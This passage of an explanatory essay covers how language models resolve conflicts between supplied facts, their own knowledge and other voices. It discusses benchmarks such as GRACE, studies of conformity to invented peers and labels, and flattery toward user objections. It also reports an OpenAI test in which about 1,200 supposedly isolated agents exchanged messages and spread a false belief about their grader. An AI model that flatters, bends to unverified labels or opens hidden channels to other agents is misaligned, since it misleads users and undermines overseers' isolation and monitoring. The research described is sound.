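### Changing only the page

Pham Van and Tran tested these predictions with GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes the facts supplied with it. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of links such as the one between a film and its director. Each question has four versions: with all the facts needed for the answer, with one of them missing, with false facts in their place, and with false facts alongside them. The model's own knowledge is the same in all four, so any change in its score comes from the supplied facts. Scores are right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions.

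No existing method did well with both true and false facts. With a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the methods that followed the supplied facts, or let the model choose, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were true and between −57 and −74 when they were false. Two methods that start from the model's memory avoided those losses but scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were true.

Pham Van and Tran ran AdaCAD on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored higher than any other method when the facts were right. But on questions the model could answer correctly by itself, false facts led to a wrong answer 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% when the model simply read them. With false facts, AdaCAD's push toward the page was almost equally strong whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). The push was somewhat stronger for false facts than for true ones. A large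 disagreement between the model and the page is therefore a weak sign that the page is wrong, yet AdaCAD relies on the page more when the disagreement is larger.

Their own method tries to keep both answers open for longer:

1. Before answering, the model writes short notes on what it knows about the supplied facts. It does this six times, because it tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
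2. A small network estimates how likely each note is to be true, and turns the estimate into a verbal hedge.
3. The model reads the facts and the hedged notes, then states what the facts imply, what it knows itself and how the two relate.
4. A classifier gives each candidate answer a probability, adjusts it for the share of pages that are right, and answers only if the best one is above one half.

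The adjustment in step 4 multiplies the odds on any answer taken from the page. The classifier learned from data in which 25% of the contexts were fully right, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose it gives a page's answer a probability of 0.4. If 75% of pages are right, the odds on a right page are 3 to 1, nine times higher than in the training data, so the adjustment raises the probability to 0.86 and the system answers. If only 10% are right, the adjustment lowers the probability to 0.18 and the system ignores that answer.

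This method scored 45.3 on GRACE with Qwen, against 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 against 27.5 with Llama. When Pham Van and Tran mixed true and false facts in different proportions and told the system what share were true, the method beat the best existing one by up to 26 points and never did significantly worse. The advantage disappeared when nearly all the facts were true. When Qwen was given false facts on questions it could answer alone, it was right 8.2% of the time with ordinary reading and 67.0% when it wrote the notes first.

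The method was also developed on GRACE, and it did less well on other data. On ClashEval, where 89% of documents contain altered facts, it still beat most methods. But with Llama it scored −29.1, while a method that ignores the document scored −9.5. The classifier gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen had little useful knowledge to check the documents against, since most of its own answers were wrong, and the method scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for ordinary reading.

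Outside a benchmark, nobody tells the system what share of pages are accurate. A developer can estimate that share by checking a sample, but it may be far off for a particular subject, as it was for the filter that misjudged one newsletter. For example, even if 95% of web pages are accurate, the only pages that ranked hot-dog-eating journalists came from people who had made up the contest.

### Pressure from other answers

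A model may also give up a correct answer because others disagree with it, even if they offer no evidence. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions, see the answers of six invented colleagues, and answer again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers with a mixed group of colleagues and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Six colleagues who were all right had less effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% with the mixed group to 51.5%.

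Part of the contrast comes from the mixed group, in which three members gave the right answer and the others each chose a different wrong one. Going from that group to six right answers is a smaller change than going to six wrong ones. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are closer together. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group more than 95% of the time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely followed one.

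Even so, rates like these can make it harmful to consult others. Suppose a model is right on 70 questions out of 100, and its colleagues always agree with one another and are also right 70% of the time, independently of the model. By consulting them, the model will correct about 11 mistakes and make about 13 new ones. The colleagues would have to be right about 74% of the time for the corrections to equal the new mistakes.

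Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less conformity. They showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven invented participants, using only questions that each model had already solved alone. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time on average, and the six models that could solve at least 70% of the questions adopted it 10.4% of the time. Asking the models to reason first halved the overall average to 6.7%. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32% of the time.

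The comparison with people is loose, because anyone can see which line is longer, whereas many of the models' questions were about science or logic. The two studies of models are also hard to reconcile. Both tested Qwen2.5-7B, which gave up more than 95% of its right answers in one and conformed at most 16.9% of the time in the other. Qu and colleagues' models saw their first answer and had to answer again in the same conversation, while Soffer and colleagues started a new one. Being asked again may itself suggest that the first answer was wrong. When all six colleagues said they were unsure, the models still changed a quarter of their answers. Qwen2.5-7B changed only 7.4% of its answers in that case, so being asked again can't fully explain its behaviour. A model's conformity rate under one procedure is a poor guide to its rate under another.

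Conformity among Asch's participants fell from 32% to about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Among the models, conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%. The larger models resisted slightly more with one ally, but most of the smaller ones kept following the wrong answer until right answers were about as common as wrong ones.

Soffer and colleagues also changed the description of the seven participants:

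| Who gave the wrong answer | How often the models adopted it |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own group, "Blue" | 16.4% |
| The other group, "Green" | 4.2% |
| Participants with a safety credential | 19.6% |
| Participants without one | 6.2% |

A colour is not evidence of accuracy, and the credential was one unverified phrase in the prompt. Anyone who can write the labels can therefore change the model's answer. With labels, a correction can even make the model more likely to repeat the error. In one set of runs, the conformity rate was 23.5% when the wrong majority had the credential, and adding one right answer from a participant without it raised the rate to 35.8%.

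Bajaj and Tiganj, whose models readily followed nine mistaken experts, also gave models opposite answers from one human and one language model. When a model changed its answer, it moved towards the human's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the prompt called the human an expert, but 28% to 40% if it called them a friend. The models responded more to the claim of expertise than to the source being human. That is reasonable if the claim is true, but the models cannot check it.

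### When a user objects

A user who tells a model that it is wrong is one more source. Users probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so an objection is some evidence of an error. Suppose they object to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A model that was 90% sure of its answer should then be 60% sure, so it should check the answer again but not yet change it. Repeating the objection adds little evidence, as with the technician's repeated reports.

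Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. A likely cause is training on human ratings, which can reward flattery.

The wording of a false claim also affects how persuasive it is. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models false statements in 19 styles and then asked about the facts. Reminders such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were especially persuasive, as were formal language, appeals to authority and the tone people use with small children. Hedged statements and reports of what somebody's brother believes were less persuasive. Giving less weight to a brother's opinion is reasonable, but a tone suited to small children doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. Larger models accepted fewer of the false statements, as did models with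 instruction tuning.

These users stated their belief before the model answered. A model that resists a false premise may still drop a correct answer when someone challenges it, so the results don't show that instruction tuning has solved the problem.

A remedy for flattery may not reduce conformity among AI agents either. Soffer and colleagues point out that ratings reward a model for pleasing its user, whereas another agent gives no ratings. A tendency to please also can't explain why models distrust a group called "Green". Soffer and colleagues think the models more likely learned this distrust from text written by people, who often trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

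### One belief in many agents

When many AI agents agree, they may all be repeating one claim. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability in 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how they spread the belief that an automated grader would inspect the transcripts of their work to judge whether it was legitimate. The grader existed but did not inspect the transcripts. Someone who counted the agents that held this belief would have badly overestimated the evidence for it, just as they would by counting the technicians who copied the first two reports.

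Agents can also reinforce a shared mistake by discussing it. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, had groups of model agents answer questions, see one another's answers and revise their own. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus at least 71% of the time, compared with at most 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference, and groups that combined different models did worse than their best member.

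Hu shows why it is difficult to undo harmful revisions after letting agents revise freely. A revision is harmful when it replaces a right answer, so a filter has to determine whether the first answer was right. A system that could determine that would have little need for the discussion. Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence and internal activations separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions. One filter caught about 95% of the harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the useful ones too.

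Hu therefore recommends acting earlier, as do Soffer and colleagues, who would have each agent commit to an answer before it sees the other agents' answers. To correct mistakes that the agents share because they learned from the same text, the group needs outside information, such as a document none of them has read or a test result.

### Responding to a conflict

*Checking the source* works well if the information about it is good. When Schlichtkrull gave models both a fact-check of a malicious document and a warning about its source, 18 of the 19 models relayed 10% or fewer of the documents. But every document was malicious, so the test didn't measure how many honest ones the models would have rejected. The fact-checks were also all correct, whereas Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated systems judge only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly.

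Records are least useful for new sources. Donations peak just after a disaster, when a genuine new appeal may have no more history than a fraudulent one. The models in that test relayed nearly every fake charity appeal when they had no help.

*Testing the claim against the world* doesn't require trust in the source, but the result has to reach the learner. In *Where Reliability Lives*, a check refused the actors' attempts to act on a falsehood they had been told. This prevented false results, but the actors kept believing the falsehood and trying to act on it because nothing in their design let them learn from a refusal. An agent that writes software can run its code and read the error message. For many claims, no such test exists or it is impractical. Testing Germain's ranking, for example, would require holding the contest.

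*Stating both answers* lets a user see the conflict, and the user may know something that settles it. Germain says that people seldom follow the links in AI summaries, so this works best when the answer itself identifies the source, as in "according to his own website." Stating both can also mislead, since setting the forum joke beside ordinary cooking advice would make glue look like a serious option. The approach doesn't work when an agent has to choose one action, such as opening or closing a valve.

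*Abstaining* is better than guessing when a mistake would be costly. Pham Van and Tran's threshold of one half is right if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. If a wrong answer costs $c$ times as much, answering with a probability $q$ of being right is worthwhile only when

$$q - c\,(1-q) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 9$, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. How well this threshold works depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and the classifier that gave a probability of 49% when it was right 18% of the time would answer far too often. On GRACE, where its probabilities were accurate, declining to answer when the probability was below one half improved scores by 3.0 to 5.9 points over always answering.
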